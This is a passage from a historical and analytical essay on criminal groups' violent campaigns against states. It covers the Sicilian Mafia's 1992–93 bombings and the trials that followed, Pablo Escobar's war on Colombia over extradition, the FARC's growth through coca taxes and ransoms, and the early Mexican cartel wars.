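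The Mafia had relied on unspoken tolerance. Politicians could accept its votes and judges could find the evidence too thin, as long as most of the dead were mafiosi and the violence looked like a Sicilian problem. After May 1992, any favour to the Mafia was a favour to Falcone's murderers, and few politicians would risk being caught doing one. With the bombings, the Mafia also gave up its main advantage by moving from alliance to confrontation on Barnes's scale of relations between crime and the state. It could not match the state's strength, since it had only a few thousand members and no territory that the army could not enter.

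The bombs were only part of the reason the state stopped tolerating the Mafia. Its tolerance was already weakening, or the convictions of 1992 would never have become final. One reason for overlooking the Christian Democrats' ties to the Mafia had been that the party kept the Communists out of power, and the end of the Cold War removed that reason. Between 1992 and 1994, a corruption scandal that began in Milan destroyed the party. Still, the Mafia's leaders seem to have decided that the bombing campaign was a mistake. Bernardo Provenzano, who led the organization after Riina's arrest, wanted it to stay out of sight, and it has not carried out a comparable campaign since.

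### What the courts decided about negotiations

In 1992 officers of the ROS, an investigative unit of Italy's Carabinieri police, secretly met Ciancimino, the former mayor, hoping to reach the bosses. Prosecutors in Palermo later argued that the officers had helped the Mafia deliver its threats to the government, and a court there agreed in 2018. Blitz Quotidiano's *Trattativa Stato-mafia* reported sentences of 12 years each for former generals Mario Mori and Antonio Subranni and former senator Marcello Dell'Utri, 8 for former colonel Giuseppe De Donno, and 28 for Bagarella.

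An appeal court acquitted the officers and Dell'Utri in September 2021. According to L'Indipendente's *Trattativa Stato-Mafia* (2022), the judges held that the negotiations took place, but that the officers committed no crime because their aim was to stop the killings.

Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione, closed the case on 27 April 2023. It confirmed that between 1992 and 1994 Cosa Nostra's leaders threatened three governments with further massacres unless they changed the prison rules for convicted mafiosi and made other concessions. But it treated the crime as an attempt, and the time limit for punishing Bagarella and another mafioso, Antonino Cinà, had run out. It also cleared the officers more fully than the appeal court had, ruling that they had no part in the threats, and it upheld Dell'Utri's acquittal. Gazzetta del Sud's *Il processo non è un tema di storia* (2023) reported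 that the judges, in their written reasons, criticized a "historiographic" approach to trials and insisted that courts keep to the facts in the charges. The association of relatives of the Florence victims called the decision "immoral", according to L'Indipendente (2023).

The judgment therefore leaves the Mafia's violent lobbying as established but rejects the claim that these officials were accomplices in it. The Mafia gained little from the campaign. In November 1993 the justice minister, Giovanni Conso, let the 41-bis regime lapse for more than 300 prisoners, a decision he later said he had made alone. But parliament made the regime permanent in 2002.

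### Cosa Nostra in 2025 and 2026

Removing leaders has worked better against Cosa Nostra than against many armed groups, probably because the state also confiscated assets and had witnesses. Police arrested Provenzano in 2006 and Matteo Messina Denaro, the last of the famous fugitives, in 2023. The DIA, Italy's national antimafia police agency, reported that in the second half of 2025 the organization still dominated crime in western Sicily but had no stable leadership that all its members accepted (Loria, 2026, *Cosa nostra, la DIA*). Its local structure is intact. The agency counted 32 families in the city of Palermo and 49 in the rest of the province, with drugs as the main business (imgpress, 2026, *Relazione Dia, droga è principale business di Cosa Nostra in Sicilia*).

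Many of the men convicted in earlier decades have served their time, and in the same report the DIA warns that released bosses are returning to command, according to TrapaniOggi's *Mafia, l'allarme della Dia* (2026). One of 13 people arrested in Palermo in June 2026 was a 75-year-old boss who was still managing power and money, according to Lo Verso's *Palermo, blitz antimafia all'Arenella con 13 arresti* (2026).

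Prison does not always stop them either. In July 2026 Palermo's chief prosecutor, Maurizio de Lucia, told parliament's antimafia commission that mafiosi get a phone within hours of arriving in jail. Gazzetta del Sud's *Allarme di De Lucia* (2026) reports his figure of 297 phones found in two Palermo prisons between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026. He called the 41-bis regime effective. He also described assault-rifle attacks on businesses around Palermo and signs that the Mafia was trying to buy mine-laying drones, which he said the authorities were not prepared to defend against.

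None of this threatens the Italian state as the Mafia did in 1992, but local government is more exposed. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the state put 43 Sicilian municipalities under outside administrators between 2001 and 2014 because of the Mafia's involvement in them. In its *Relazione sull'attività svolta nell'anno 2025* (2026), the Sicilian parliament's antimafia commission also reports that extortion, the oldest part of the Mafia's business, is growing again and that victims put up with it.

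## The Medellín cartel's war on the Colombian state

By the time Riina ordered the bombings of 1992, the Medellín cartel had already fought a longer campaign of the same kind and won its main demand. In June 1991 the assembly writing Colombia's new constitution voted to ban the extradition of Colombians for trial abroad. Pablo Escobar, the cartel's leader, had attacked the state for seven years to get that ban, and he surrendered the day it passed. Police killed him two and a half years later.

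### From smugglers to a coalition

In the 1970s Colombian smugglers of emeralds, cigarettes and marijuana began buying coca paste in Peru and Bolivia, refining it in Colombia and flying the cocaine to the United States. By the end of the decade the larger exporters around Medellín, including Escobar, the Ochoa brothers and Carlos Lehder, were pooling shipments to share the cost of flights and the risk of losing a load. They were less organized than the word "cartel" suggests, since each man kept his own business.

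A kidnapping turned these partners into a military alliance. The M-19, a left-wing guerrilla group, had begun kidnapping traffickers and their relatives for ransom, and in 1981 it seized a member of the Ochoa family. That November, as many as 200 traffickers met and agreed to fund a private force called Muerte a Secuestradores (Death to Kidnappers), or MAS. *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War* (Lessing, 2012) reports that MAS worked secretly with army and police units and captured, tortured and murdered dozens, perhaps hundreds, of people linked to the M-19. The guerrillas released their captive and stopped kidnapping traffickers. The traffickers had learned to act together, and they now paid Escobar for protection, an arrangement that Lessing compares to a Mafia protection racket.

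Nobody has reliable financial figures for the cocaine business. In a memorandum to the government in May 1984, leading traffickers put their own income at about $2 billion a year. *Forbes* magazine estimated Escobar's fortune at more than $2 billion in 1987. Economists have generally put Colombia's total income from illegal drugs in the 1980s at between $1 billion and $4 billion a year, around a twentieth of the economy. These estimates do not fit the claim, often made in popular histories, that the cartel took in $420 million a week in the mid-1980s. That would be about $22 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of everything Colombia produced.

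Officials had reasons to tolerate the traffickers. The country needed dollars, and from the mid-1970s the central bank bought them at a counter where clerks didn't ask where the money came from. The cocaine harmed mostly foreigners. MAS was killing guerrillas whom the army also wanted dead. Politicians took the traffickers' money, and Brookings (2016) notes the allegation that traffickers had supported the campaign of Belisario Betancur, president from 1982 to 1986.

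### Escobar in Congress

Escobar entered politics openly. He paid for football fields in the slums of Medellín and built a neighborhood for families who had been living on a rubbish dump. In 1982 he ran for Congress as Jairo Ortega's alternate. Both men had first joined New Liberalism, a reform movement led by Luis Carlos Galán and Rodrigo Lara Bonilla. The movement refused drug money and expelled them for that reason. They moved to the faction of Alberto Santofimio, an established Liberal politician, and won. In 1983 the news magazine *Semana* ran a friendly profile of Escobar that called him a local Robin Hood.

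Betancur made Lara Bonilla his justice minister, and Lara began investigating "hot money" in politics. Ortega responded in Congress with evidence, arranged by Escobar, that Lara himself had accepted a trafficker's contribution. Lara then publicly called Escobar a trafficker, and the newspaper *El Espectador* reprinted a report of Escobar's 1976 arrest with a shipment of cocaine. By October 1983 Lara had forced Escobar out of Congress. In March 1984 police working with US intelligence raided Tranquilandia, a complex of jungle laboratories, and seized 14 metric tons of cocaine, the world's largest haul up to then.

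Gunmen working for Escobar killed Lara in Bogotá on 30 April 1984. Betancur, who had opposed extradition, announced at the funeral that he would enforce it, and Escobar, Lehder and the Ochoas fled to Panama.

### Why extradition was the central dispute

Colombia and the United States signed an extradition treaty in 1979. Inside Colombia, a rich trafficker could usually defeat a prosecution. After his arrest in 1976, Escobar bribed judges, and when the case still looked likely to reach court, he had the arresting officers murdered. He could not use these methods on a judge in Florida. After Colombia extradited Lehder in 1987, a US court sentenced him to life plus 135 years.

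Colombian leaders could also give way on extradition. Legalizing cocaine would have broken international treaties and lost them US support, but they could refuse to hand over their own citizens, and many Colombians who had no sympathy for traffickers thought they should. Escobar and his allies called themselves Los Extraditables, adopted the motto "Better a tomb in Colombia than a jail in the United States," and campaigned against the extradition treaty as unpatriotic.

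The traffickers tried bargaining first. After meeting a former Colombian president and the country's inspector general in Panama, they offered in a memorandum of May 1984 to leave the business and dismantle their laboratories if they could return home without fear of extradition. The offer leaked to the press, and Betancur rejected it. The first extraditions took place in January 1985.

### The Palace of Justice

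On 6 November 1985, about 35 M-19 guerrillas seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá, where the Supreme Court sat, and took hundreds of hostages. They said they wanted to put President Betancur on trial for betraying a peace process. The army attacked with armored vehicles, and after 28 hours around 100 people were dead, including 11 Supreme Court justices. According to *Las responsabilidades del holocausto* (Cardona Alzate, 2022), the authorities had known of the plot for 18 days, but no soldiers were guarding the building when the guerrillas arrived.

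The cartel's role in the attack is still disputed. Traffickers had been threatening the justices, who were about to consider whether the extradition treaty was constitutional, and a fire destroyed thousands of case files. Escobar's son has said his father did not plan the attack but gave the M-19 $1 million. But an official inquiry concluded in 1986 that the guerrillas had not set out to destroy the files, and copies of the extradition papers existed elsewhere. Surviving members of the M-19, including Gustavo Petro, who later became Colombia's president, deny any link to drug traffickers. Escobar may well have given the group money, since he and the M-19 had been on good terms after the MAS affair, but a payment would not prove that he chose the target.

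Investigators also disagree about who caused the deaths. A truth commission set up by the Supreme Court, the Comisión de la Verdad, found that the army may have been responsible for the worst fire, but could not say that soldiers had started it on purpose. It also rejected the 1986 inquiry's view that the missing cafeteria workers had died as hostages on the fourth floor, because witnesses and film placed several of them outside, alive and in military custody. Cardona Alzate blames the M-19, the president and the armed forces, and argues that their responsibility has never been settled for reasons of political convenience.

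### Murders and bombs, 1985 to 1989

The cartel killed people at every level of the justice system, including the judge who charged Escobar with Lara's murder, the police colonel who had led the Tranquilandia raid and, in January 1988, the inspector general, Carlos Mauro Hoyos. Gunmen also murdered Guillermo Cano, the editor of *El Espectador*, in December 1986. Five days earlier, the Supreme Court had struck down the law approving the treaty, on the technicality that an acting president had signed it. President Virgilio Barco signed the law again, and in 1987 the court rejected it a second time.

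Galán was the clear favorite to win the presidency in 1990, and he supported extradition. Gunmen shot him at a campaign rally outside Bogotá on 18 August 1989, hours after other gunmen killed the police commander of Antioquia, Medellín's department. Colombian courts later convicted Santofimio of urging Escobar to have Galán killed. They also convicted Miguel Maza Márquez, the head of the DAS security service, of leaving Galán poorly protected.

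Barco declared war on the cartel and restored extradition by decree. On 27 November a bomb brought down an Avianca airliner, killing all 107 people on board and three on the ground. The bomb was meant for César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as candidate, but he was not on the plane. On 6 December a truck bomb outside the DAS headquarters killed about 60 people and wounded hundreds. Its target, Maza Márquez, survived. In Medellín, Escobar offered several thousand dollars for each policeman killed, and young gunmen murdered hundreds of them.

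### Hostages, a new constitution and a private prison

Gaviria won the election, and the Extraditables declared a truce shortly before he took office in August 1990. He responded by treating the violence and the drug trade as separate problems, which Barco had not done, and said that ending the violence mattered more. Under a policy called *sometimiento* (submission to justice), traffickers who surrendered and confessed could expect shorter sentences and trial in Colombia.

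Escobar wanted firmer guarantees. Within weeks of the inauguration he began kidnapping prominent people, including Diana Turbay, a journalist and the daughter of a former president, and an editor of *El Tiempo*, the leading daily. The hostages' relatives and two former presidents pressed the government to offer him the amnesty it had given the M-19. Officials spent almost nine months bargaining over confessions, extradition and prison conditions while insisting that there was nothing to negotiate, a stance Lessing calls posturing. Escobar's men murdered one hostage, and Turbay died during a police raid. The last hostages went free in May 1991.

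On 19 June the constitutional assembly voted 51 to 13 to ban the extradition of Colombians by birth. Reports of bribes and threats to delegates were common, but the ban also had sincere supporters, so the cartel's violence was probably not the only reason it passed. Escobar surrendered within hours and moved into La Catedral, a hillside prison near Medellín built largely to his wishes.

He ran his business from there for a year. In July 1992 he ordered the killing of two of his partners, Gerardo Moncada and Fernando Galeano. When the government tried to move him to an ordinary prison, he escaped. In a cable published by the National Security Archive (2008), the US embassy called the transfer a correct decision "executed with unbelievable incompetence" and blamed its failure mainly on corruption.

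### The hunt for Escobar

The government assigned the Search Bloc, a special force under police colonel Hugo Martínez, to find Escobar. US aircraft flew over Colombia to intercept his calls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2000) described a team at the US embassy that included drug agents, Delta Force commandos and an electronic surveillance unit called Centra Spike.

Escobar's rivals were hunting him too. In early 1993 a group called Los Pepes, short for "People Persecuted by Pablo Escobar", began killing his associates and destroying his family's property. Fidel Castaño, a paramilitary chief who had once worked with Escobar, led the group, and the rival Cali cartel funded it. In March 1993 Los Pepes killed two of Escobar's senior lieutenants, and the security forces killed two others.

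The police and the vigilantes were in contact. According to US intelligence, the national police chief said in April that he had told an officer to stay in touch with Castaño to collect intelligence. Gaviria then ordered the cooperation to stop and had a police commander tell Los Pepes to disband. The CIA investigated whether the group had received US intelligence, but the National Security Archive obtained only censored papers that do not reveal the findings.

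On 2 December 1993 the Search Bloc traced a call between Escobar and his son to a house in Medellín and shot Escobar as he fled across the roof. Police had hunted him without success from 1989 to 1991. The second hunt probably succeeded because he had driven away his allies by killing Moncada and Galeano. Men who knew his hiding places, his lawyers and his bookkeepers were now helping his enemies, and he had less money and fewer guards each time one of his men died or surrendered.

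### Violent lobbying and conditional repression

Lessing uses this case to explain why traffickers fight a state they don't want to overthrow. Attacks on police and judges weaken enforcement and reduce the bribes traffickers have to pay. Violent lobbying pressures political leaders over policy, and he argues that it makes sense only when those leaders have a real choice. This lobbying also requires cooperation, because every trafficker benefits from a ban on extradition whether or not he helped pay for the bombs. Colombia met both conditions in the early 1980s, because extradition policy was still undecided and MAS had already united the traffickers.

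Rafael Pardo, Gaviria's defense minister, has questioned whether extradition caused the war. Much of the violence came between 1986 and 1989, when extradition was mostly not in force, and the state restored it in response to murders. Lessing replies that only part of Escobar's violence was meant to lobby leaders. Escobar had begun attacking police and judges years earlier, and he still had reason to do so when he could gain little by threatening leaders. Lessing also cites widespread reports that Escobar had Galán killed to keep extradition from returning.

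Lessing's second argument concerns conditional repression, in which the state punishes traffickers more severely if they use violence. The logic is easiest to see in a simplified form. Suppose that attacking the state brings a trafficker a gain of $b$, and that repression costs him $r_f$ if he fights and $r_h$ if he hides. He fights when

$$b > r_f - r_h$$

A crackdown on all traffickers raises both costs equally, so the right-hand side does not change. The crackdown also raises $b$, because there is more repression to escape. A government that goes easier on peaceful traffickers lowers $r_h$ and gives them a reason to stay peaceful.

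The Colombian record only partly fits this. The state punished violence, cracking down immediately after the murders of Lara and Galán, but Escobar went on fighting. In 2012 Lessing suggested that Escobar had learned from the guerrillas, to whom the state offered peace terms after failing to defeat them. Lessing's later book chapter, *Colombia* (2017), classes the crackdown of 1983 to 1986 as unconditional. That seems fair for traffickers as a group, because the state pursued all of them for a murder that Escobar had ordered, so those who had stayed peaceful gained little by doing so.

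From 1987 the state concentrated on Medellín and largely left the less violent Cali traffickers alone. Cali turned on Medellín in 1988 and later helped to destroy Escobar. This is good evidence that Cali benefited from being less violent, but weaker evidence that the state's policy caused it to be less violent. By Lessing's own account, the Cali leaders had preferred to work with the state since the early 1980s, before it treated them differently from Medellín.

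The surrender policy is a better test of the theory. The three Ochoa brothers surrendered between December 1990 and February 1991, months before the constitutional ban on extradition, and stayed in prison. Escobar kept his hostages until May and surrendered only when he had both lenient terms and the ban, so it is unclear which of the two persuaded him. After he escaped, the government withdrew the offer and he returned to bombing, as the theory predicts.

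### Cocaine after the cartel

A drawback of conditional repression is that the traffickers whom the state spares keep their money and can use it to buy influence. In February 1994 Ernesto Samper, then running for president, told the US ambassador that the Cali cartel "is worse" than Escobar because it had penetrated almost every level of society. Samper won, and evidence soon emerged that Cali had paid for much of his campaign. He denied knowing about the money. Under US pressure, his government arrested most of the Cali leaders in 1995, and in 1997 Colombia's Congress removed the ban on extradition.

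By then Colombia had dismantled both of its major cartels, but the cocaine trade was as large as ever. The United Nations estimated that the world produced about 770 metric tons of cocaine in 1993, the year Escobar died, and about 930 in 1995. Smaller exporters took over the routes. Castaño's brother Carlos united the paramilitary groups into a national army funded partly by cocaine, and coca growing spread through southern Colombia, where the FARC guerrillas taxed it.

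## The FARC's growth from rural guerrilla band to cocaine-financed army

By the time Escobar died, the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) had been fighting the state for almost thirty years. The government had seldom worried about it during the first eighteen. The group grew out of La Violencia, a conflict between supporters of the Liberal and Conservative parties that killed at least 200,000 people between 1946 and 1960. Peasants fleeing the killing settled remote valleys and formed armed self-defense groups, some of them under the Communist Party.

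In May 1964 the army sent 2,000 soldiers against the guerrillas' camps around Marquetalia, in the mountains of Tolima. Their leader, a former storekeeper known as Manuel Marulanda, escaped before the troops arrived. According to AS/COA's *The FARC and Colombia's 50-Year Civil Conflict*, only 48 men were left when the survivors regrouped two months later. They took the name FARC in 1966. *The FARC and Colombia's Illegal Drug Trade* (Otis, 2014) puts their force at 350 at that time.

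### Why the FARC stayed small

The Communist Party set the FARC's politics and did not expect peasants to make a revolution. According to Aguilera Peña's *Guerrilla y población civil*, the party held the guerrillas in reserve for a future showdown with the oligarchy or the United States. In its early program, the FARC asked for land titles, debt relief and guaranteed crop prices. Neither Cuba nor the Soviet bloc gave it much money.

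In 1967 the FARC suffered a defeat in which it lost its second-in-command and most of its weapons. According to the sociologist Pécaut's *Las FARC* (2008), it could afterwards gather only 700 or 800 fighters, all part-time. In 1975 it considered disbanding. The interior minister at the time recalled that the FARC wrote to President Alfonso López Michelsen about disbanding, but the generals were so sure the group was dying that they persuaded the president to refuse.

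### The plan of 1982

The FARC's leaders decided in 1978 to build a national army and take power. At a conference in 1982 they voted to double the number of fronts, as their regional units were called, and drew up an eight-year plan to reach the capital with 28,000 fighters. By then the guerrillas had gained sympathy because President Julio César Turbay's government had tortured and jailed left-wing activists since 1978, and the wars in Central America made revolution look possible.

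| Year | Fighters | Fronts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 48 | – | AS/COA |
| 1966 | 350 | – | Otis |
| About 1975 | 700–800, part-time | – | Pécaut |
| 1982 | 2,000 | 15 | Pécaut |
| 1990 | 8,000 | 40 | Pécaut |
| 2000 | 17,000 | More than 60 | Pécaut |

Juan Carlos Pinzón, a later defense minister, gave higher figures: 6,000 fighters in 1982 and about 20,000 at the peak in the early 2000s. The 1982 figure matters for any argument about cocaine's role in the FARC's growth. If the FARC had 2,000 fighters that year, it grew by about 19% a year in the 1980s and 8% a year in the 1990s, so its fastest growth came before Colombia's coca boom. If it had 6,000, it grew by only about 4% a year in the 1980s. The lower figure is easier to believe, because 6,000 fighters in 15 fronts would mean 400 in each, twice as many as in 1990.

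### Taxes on coca

FARC leaders had long considered the drug trade counterrevolutionary and feared that its money would corrupt their fighters, but in 1982 they began taxing it to pay for the new army, according to Otis. But Stanford University's *Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia* dates the group's drug income to the late 1970s, and some fronts may well have started taxing the trade before the leadership approved.

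The FARC first charged a 10% tax on each kilogram of coca base, the crude product that farmers and small processors make from the leaf. It then added fees for laboratories in its territory and for every drug flight that took off there. In return, it protected the growers.

Two changes in the 1990s greatly increased what the FARC could tax. The smaller traffickers who replaced the Medellín and Cali cartels needed someone to protect their shipments. And when Peru's military began shooting down planes that carried coca paste to Colombia, much of the planting moved to Colombia's southern jungles, which the FARC already controlled. By 2000 Colombia had more than 400,000 acres of coca, enough for 680 tons of cocaine a year.

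The FARC also did some trading of its own. Luiz Fernando da Costa, a Brazilian trafficker captured in 2001, said he had paid it $500 a kilogram and $15,000 a flight to help him export more than 200 tons in the previous year. Those payments would have brought in over $100 million from a single customer, but the shipments would have been nearly a third of Colombia's output, so he may have been exaggerating. Some units later delivered cocaine to buyers across the border, which could triple their profit per kilogram, but they were not especially good at it. In one deal, the FARC and another guerrilla group, the National Liberation Army (ELN), planned to send 50 kilograms to New York but got less than half onto the ship.

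### Ransoms, extortion and the income estimates

Prosecutors estimate that the FARC collected more than $1.1 billion in ransoms between 1996 and 2012, or about $65 million a year, according to Colombia Reports' *Insurgency Inc*. The fronts held the hostages, but the money went to the leadership, which could spend it where the war required. The FARC also extorted money from companies. Victims say the banana company Chiquita paid it an average of $32,000 a year from 1989 to 1999. Estrada, in *Economía de guerra y narcotráfico*, attributes nearly half of guerrilla income to kidnapping and extortion and nearly half to taxes on coca growers.

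Estimates of the FARC's total income vary widely. In 2012 Pinzón put its drug income alone at $2.4 billion to $3.5 billion a year, while the attorney general's office put its income from all sources at $1.1 billion. The Christian Science Monitor's *FARC 'earns $2.4 to $3.5 billion' from drugs, says Colombian government* cites a UN estimate from 2003 of no more than $342 million, including $204 million from drugs. The researcher Ricardo Vargas put the total at about $150 million.

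Much of the difference comes from assumptions about the stage of the trade at which the FARC earned its money. Pinzón took the value of Colombia's whole drug market and assigned the FARC 40% to 50% of it. The research group InSight Crime started from the roughly 180 tons of cocaine a year that came from coca fields under FARC control. The FARC would have earned $45 million by only taxing the coca base used to make that cocaine, about $500 million by selling the cocaine inside Colombia, or $1.8 billion by delivering it to Central America. The FARC did some of each, and InSight Crime's estimate was "well over $200 million".

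The date of an estimate also matters, because cocaine output fell by more than half between 2000 and 2013. Pinzón gave his figure just before peace talks opened, so he also had a political motive. According to Colombia Reports' *How much money does the FARC have?* (2015), even the FARC's commanders may not have known the total, because fronts did not declare all their income to them.

The cost of maintaining fighters provides a rough check on estimates of the FARC's income. León Valencia, a former treasurer of the ELN, estimates that a fighter costs about $6,000 a year, while a government consultant puts the figure at $12,000. In 2014 the FARC had about 10,000 members, counting part-timers. An income of $1.1 billion would have come to $110,000 per member, and there was little evidence of hidden savings on that scale. A few hundred million dollars a year is more plausible. InSight Crime's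 *FARC riches yearly income up to 580 million* puts the upper limit at $580 million for 2015–16, when gold mining had replaced kidnapping as a source of income.

### The offensives of 1996 to 1998 and the demilitarized zone

The M-19 and several other guerrilla groups disarmed around 1990, but the FARC did not. In 1985, it and the Communists had founded a party, the Patriotic Union, to run in elections. Paramilitaries and drug traffickers, sometimes with help from members of the security forces, then murdered much of the party's membership. Aguilera Peña argues that these killings settled the FARC's decision to fight on until it won.

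By the mid-1990s the FARC could attack in groups of several hundred. In August 1996 it overran an army base at Las Delicias, in the south, killing about 30 soldiers and capturing 60. In March 1998, at El Billar, it killed more than 60 men from an elite counter-guerrilla battalion. That November, more than a thousand guerrillas captured Mitú, the capital of a jungle department, and held it for about three days. The US Defense Intelligence Agency warned in 1998 that the FARC and its trafficking allies could defeat the government within five years.

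President Andrés Pastrana, who took office that year, agreed to withdraw soldiers and police from 16,000 square miles of southern Colombia, an area the size of Switzerland, so that peace talks could begin. The FARC used the zone to train fighters, hide hostages, grow coca and meet foreign traffickers, and it hardly negotiated. The government had changed its policy under force, since it gave up this much territory just to start talks. At that point the FARC clearly had the power to threaten the state, although it never held a large city and polls put its approval at around 2%. It had not won the zone in battle, however, and the army reoccupied the main towns within days when Pastrana ended the talks in February 2002.

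### How the state recovered

After the defeats of the late 1990s, the army replaced many conscripts with professional soldiers and acquired helicopters to move them quickly. In 2000 the US Congress approved Plan Colombia, a $1.3 billion aid package for Colombia and its neighbors. At first the military aid was officially restricted to fighting drugs, because US politicians feared another Vietnam. Congress lifted that restriction in 2002, and by 2014 total US aid had reached $9.3 billion. Álvaro Uribe, elected president in 2002, launched a long offensive that drove the FARC away from the main population centers and cut its numbers by about half.

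Paramilitaries also weakened the FARC, through atrocities. Carlos Castaño's national paramilitary force, the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC), mostly attacked civilians it accused of helping the guerrillas, often in collaboration with Colombian army units. Landowners also financed the AUC, and many politicians courted it. Even before it formed in 1997, paramilitaries had taken Urabá, the FARC's outlet to the Caribbean. But their violence also drove peasants off their land, some of whom joined the FARC.

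Air power made a column of several hundred men an easy target, which changed how the FARC could fight. The CIA helped Colombia find FARC commanders and hit them with satellite-guided bombs, killing at least two dozen, including the senior leader Raúl Reyes in 2008. The FARC did not break up, perhaps because its hierarchy allowed it to replace dead commanders.

Desertion may have hurt the FARC more. *El costo de negociar mal* (Arias, Flórez and Tobo, 2026) reports that 20,146 FARC members have demobilized individually since 2001, compared with 14,399 under the peace accord. If nearly all the individual departures came before the accord, the FARC lost more than 1,200 people a year to desertion, whereas in the 1990s it had grown by only about 900 a year.

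The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) estimates that the FARC had 10,000 to 15,000 fighters in 2008. During the peace talks that began in Havana in 2012, the government counted 8,000, but Colombian researchers cited in InSight Crime's *Report traces how FARC wages war while it talks peace* counted about 11,000. The FARC was still far from collapse, but it could no longer hope to take Bogotá. The 2016 accord promised it seats in Congress, lighter sentences for those who confessed, and land reform.

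### Did cocaine cause the growth?

Cocaine money paid for much of the army. At $6,000 to $12,000 a fighter, 17,000 fighters would cost roughly $100 million to $200 million a year. Ransoms of $65 million would support between 5,000 and 11,000 of them. This calculation is crude because it applies later costs to the year 2000, but it suggests that without cocaine the FARC would have been considerably smaller, but still much larger than in 1982.

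The histories of other groups also suggest that cocaine doesn't fully explain the FARC's growth. All of Colombia's main guerrilla groups expanded in the early 1980s, and Pécaut notes that the ELN drew its income from oil companies and the Maoist EPL from the banana trade. Economists have since linked both coca and oil income to violence in Colombian municipalities. The AUC had closer ties to traffickers than the FARC did, but it demobilized within a decade of its founding.

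The FARC used its money more effectively than its rivals did, probably because it was better organized. Pécaut attributes its cohesion to its members' shared peasant background and to a habit of putting military action ahead of political debate, which gave them fewer reasons to split. Only two significant factions broke away after 1980, and both soon failed. The leaders of one executed more than 160 of their own followers as suspected informers.

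Land conflict supplied the FARC's first members and, later, a population with reason to distrust the state. But it was much older than the FARC's rapid growth, so it cannot explain the timing. The absence of the state contributed to the cocaine income, because coca planting moved to places where no police would destroy it and where the FARC could already collect a tax. The FARC's territory therefore helped bring in cocaine money, which in turn helped the FARC gain territory. The FARC first decided to build an army, and cocaine then seems to have determined how large it became.

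### Colombia's armed groups since 2016

Some fronts rejected the accord, and other fighters took up arms again later, blaming the government for breaking its promises. According to Collins and Alsema's *Illegal Armed Groups Almanac* (2026), attempts to reunite them failed and many split into rival factions. Other armed groups moved into areas the FARC had left.

Gustavo Petro, president from 2022 to 2026, tried to negotiate with nearly all of the country's armed groups at once under a policy he called Total Peace. According to official counts cited by Arias and colleagues, their membership rose from 15,120 in December 2022 to 28,802 in July 2026. The largest group, the Clan del Golfo, which descends from the paramilitaries, had 10,268 members, and the ELN had 7,123. FARC dissidents had 10,424, about twice as many as in 2022. Of these, 4,480 followed a commander known as Iván Mordisco and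 3,001 followed his rival Calarcá.

Arias and colleagues think ceasefires and a halt to bombing helped the groups expand, but they also blame a decade of weak security policy and say cause and effect are hard to prove. Petro's government said it had "neutralized" 16,285 members through captures, killings, surrenders and the removal of children from the ranks. If both sets of figures are right, the groups recruited about 30,000 people in four years.

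The counts are open to question. Gonzalez Posso (2026), in *Metodologías oscuras en tiempos nublados*, objects that they combine armed fighters with undefined "support networks" and that the organizations repeating them publish no method. Many recent recruits are lookouts, who need little training and cost little to keep, so comparing 28,802 with the FARC's 17,000 fighters in 2000 is misleading. Claims about territory also need care. Armed groups occupy 420,000 square kilometers, according to a secret military document reported in Semana's *Exclusivo* (2026). The magazine called this half the country, but it is closer to 37%.

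The current groups are also fighting each other, and the number of areas they dispute doubled from 7 to 14 between 2022 and 2026. None of them has a plan like the FARC's old one to march on Bogotá, but they have become more dangerous to the security forces, which lost 174 members in 2025, 72% more than the year before. Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, has abandoned the talks and promised a purely military approach. By the end of August 2026, bombings and ground operations against the Mordisco and Calarcá factions had killed at least 18 people, according to *Gobierno reporta fuerte ofensiva militar contra las disidencias de ‘Mordisco’ y ‘Calarcá’* (Ortiz Anaguano, 2026).

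## Mexican cartels after 2006

The smaller Colombian exporters who took over after Escobar's death sold more and more of their cocaine to Mexican traffickers, who until then had mostly carried it across the US border for a fee. Unlike Escobar, the Mexicans had the advantage of a settled arrangement with their own government. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had ruled Mexico since 1929, and its officials took bribes to protect a few large organizations, which kept violence fairly low. In the early 1990s senior national politicians loosely controlled all the cartels, and newcomers found it hard to become important, according to political scientist Beatriz Magaloni in East Idaho News' *Mexican Government's War on Drugs Tied to Increase in Homicides*.

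### Elections and the loss of protection

*Votes, Drugs, and Violence* (Trejo and Ley 2020) argues that criminal groups succeed only when they have informal protection from the state. A trafficker's protection depended on particular police commanders and prosecutors. When an opposition party won a governorship, the new governor replaced them, and a cartel could no longer tell who would protect it or whether a rival had already bought their successors. *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico* (Trejo and Ley 2017) found that cartels then built private militias to defend themselves against rivals and the new authorities. The first major war broke out in Tijuana, in Baja California, where in 1989 the PRI lost control of a state for the first time in the century.

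According to a review by PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, the evidence consists of dozens of interviews and counts of criminal killings and attacks on public authorities from 1995 to 2012. Changes in a state's governing party were associated with more violence. The theory that these changes caused the violence explains why cartels were fighting in the 1990s, before any large federal campaign against them. But states did not change parties at random, and the growing cocaine trade gave cartels more to fight over in the same years.

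The most important militia was the Zetas. In the late 1990s Osiel Cárdenas Guillén, the leader of the Gulf Cartel, hired about 30 deserters from the army's special forces as bodyguards and enforcers. They knew how to gather intelligence, plan ambushes and train recruits, and rival cartels had to build forces that could match them. The army captured Cárdenas in 2003, and Mexico extradited him to the United States in 2007. The Zetas broke away in 2010 and fought their former employers. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) speculates that the split could not have happened if Cárdenas had stayed in power.

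### The army deployment of 2006

Felipe Calderón, of the conservative National Action Party (PAN), became president in December 2006 and within days sent several thousand soldiers and federal police to Michoacán, his home state. He then extended the campaign to other states, targeting cartels whether or not they were violent. Lessing thinks this kind of repression gives traffickers no reason to avoid violence. Mexico had fewer than 9,000 murders in 2007 and nearly 36,000 in 2021, according to Prieto-Curiel and colleagues.

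The increase alone does not prove that the crackdown caused it, because the president sent troops to places that were already violent. To get around this problem, *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) compared municipalities where the PAN candidate for mayor had barely won with others where the PAN candidate had barely lost. The winner of such a close race is almost random, so the two groups should have been alike on average except for the mayor's party. PAN mayors were more likely to cooperate with the president's campaign.

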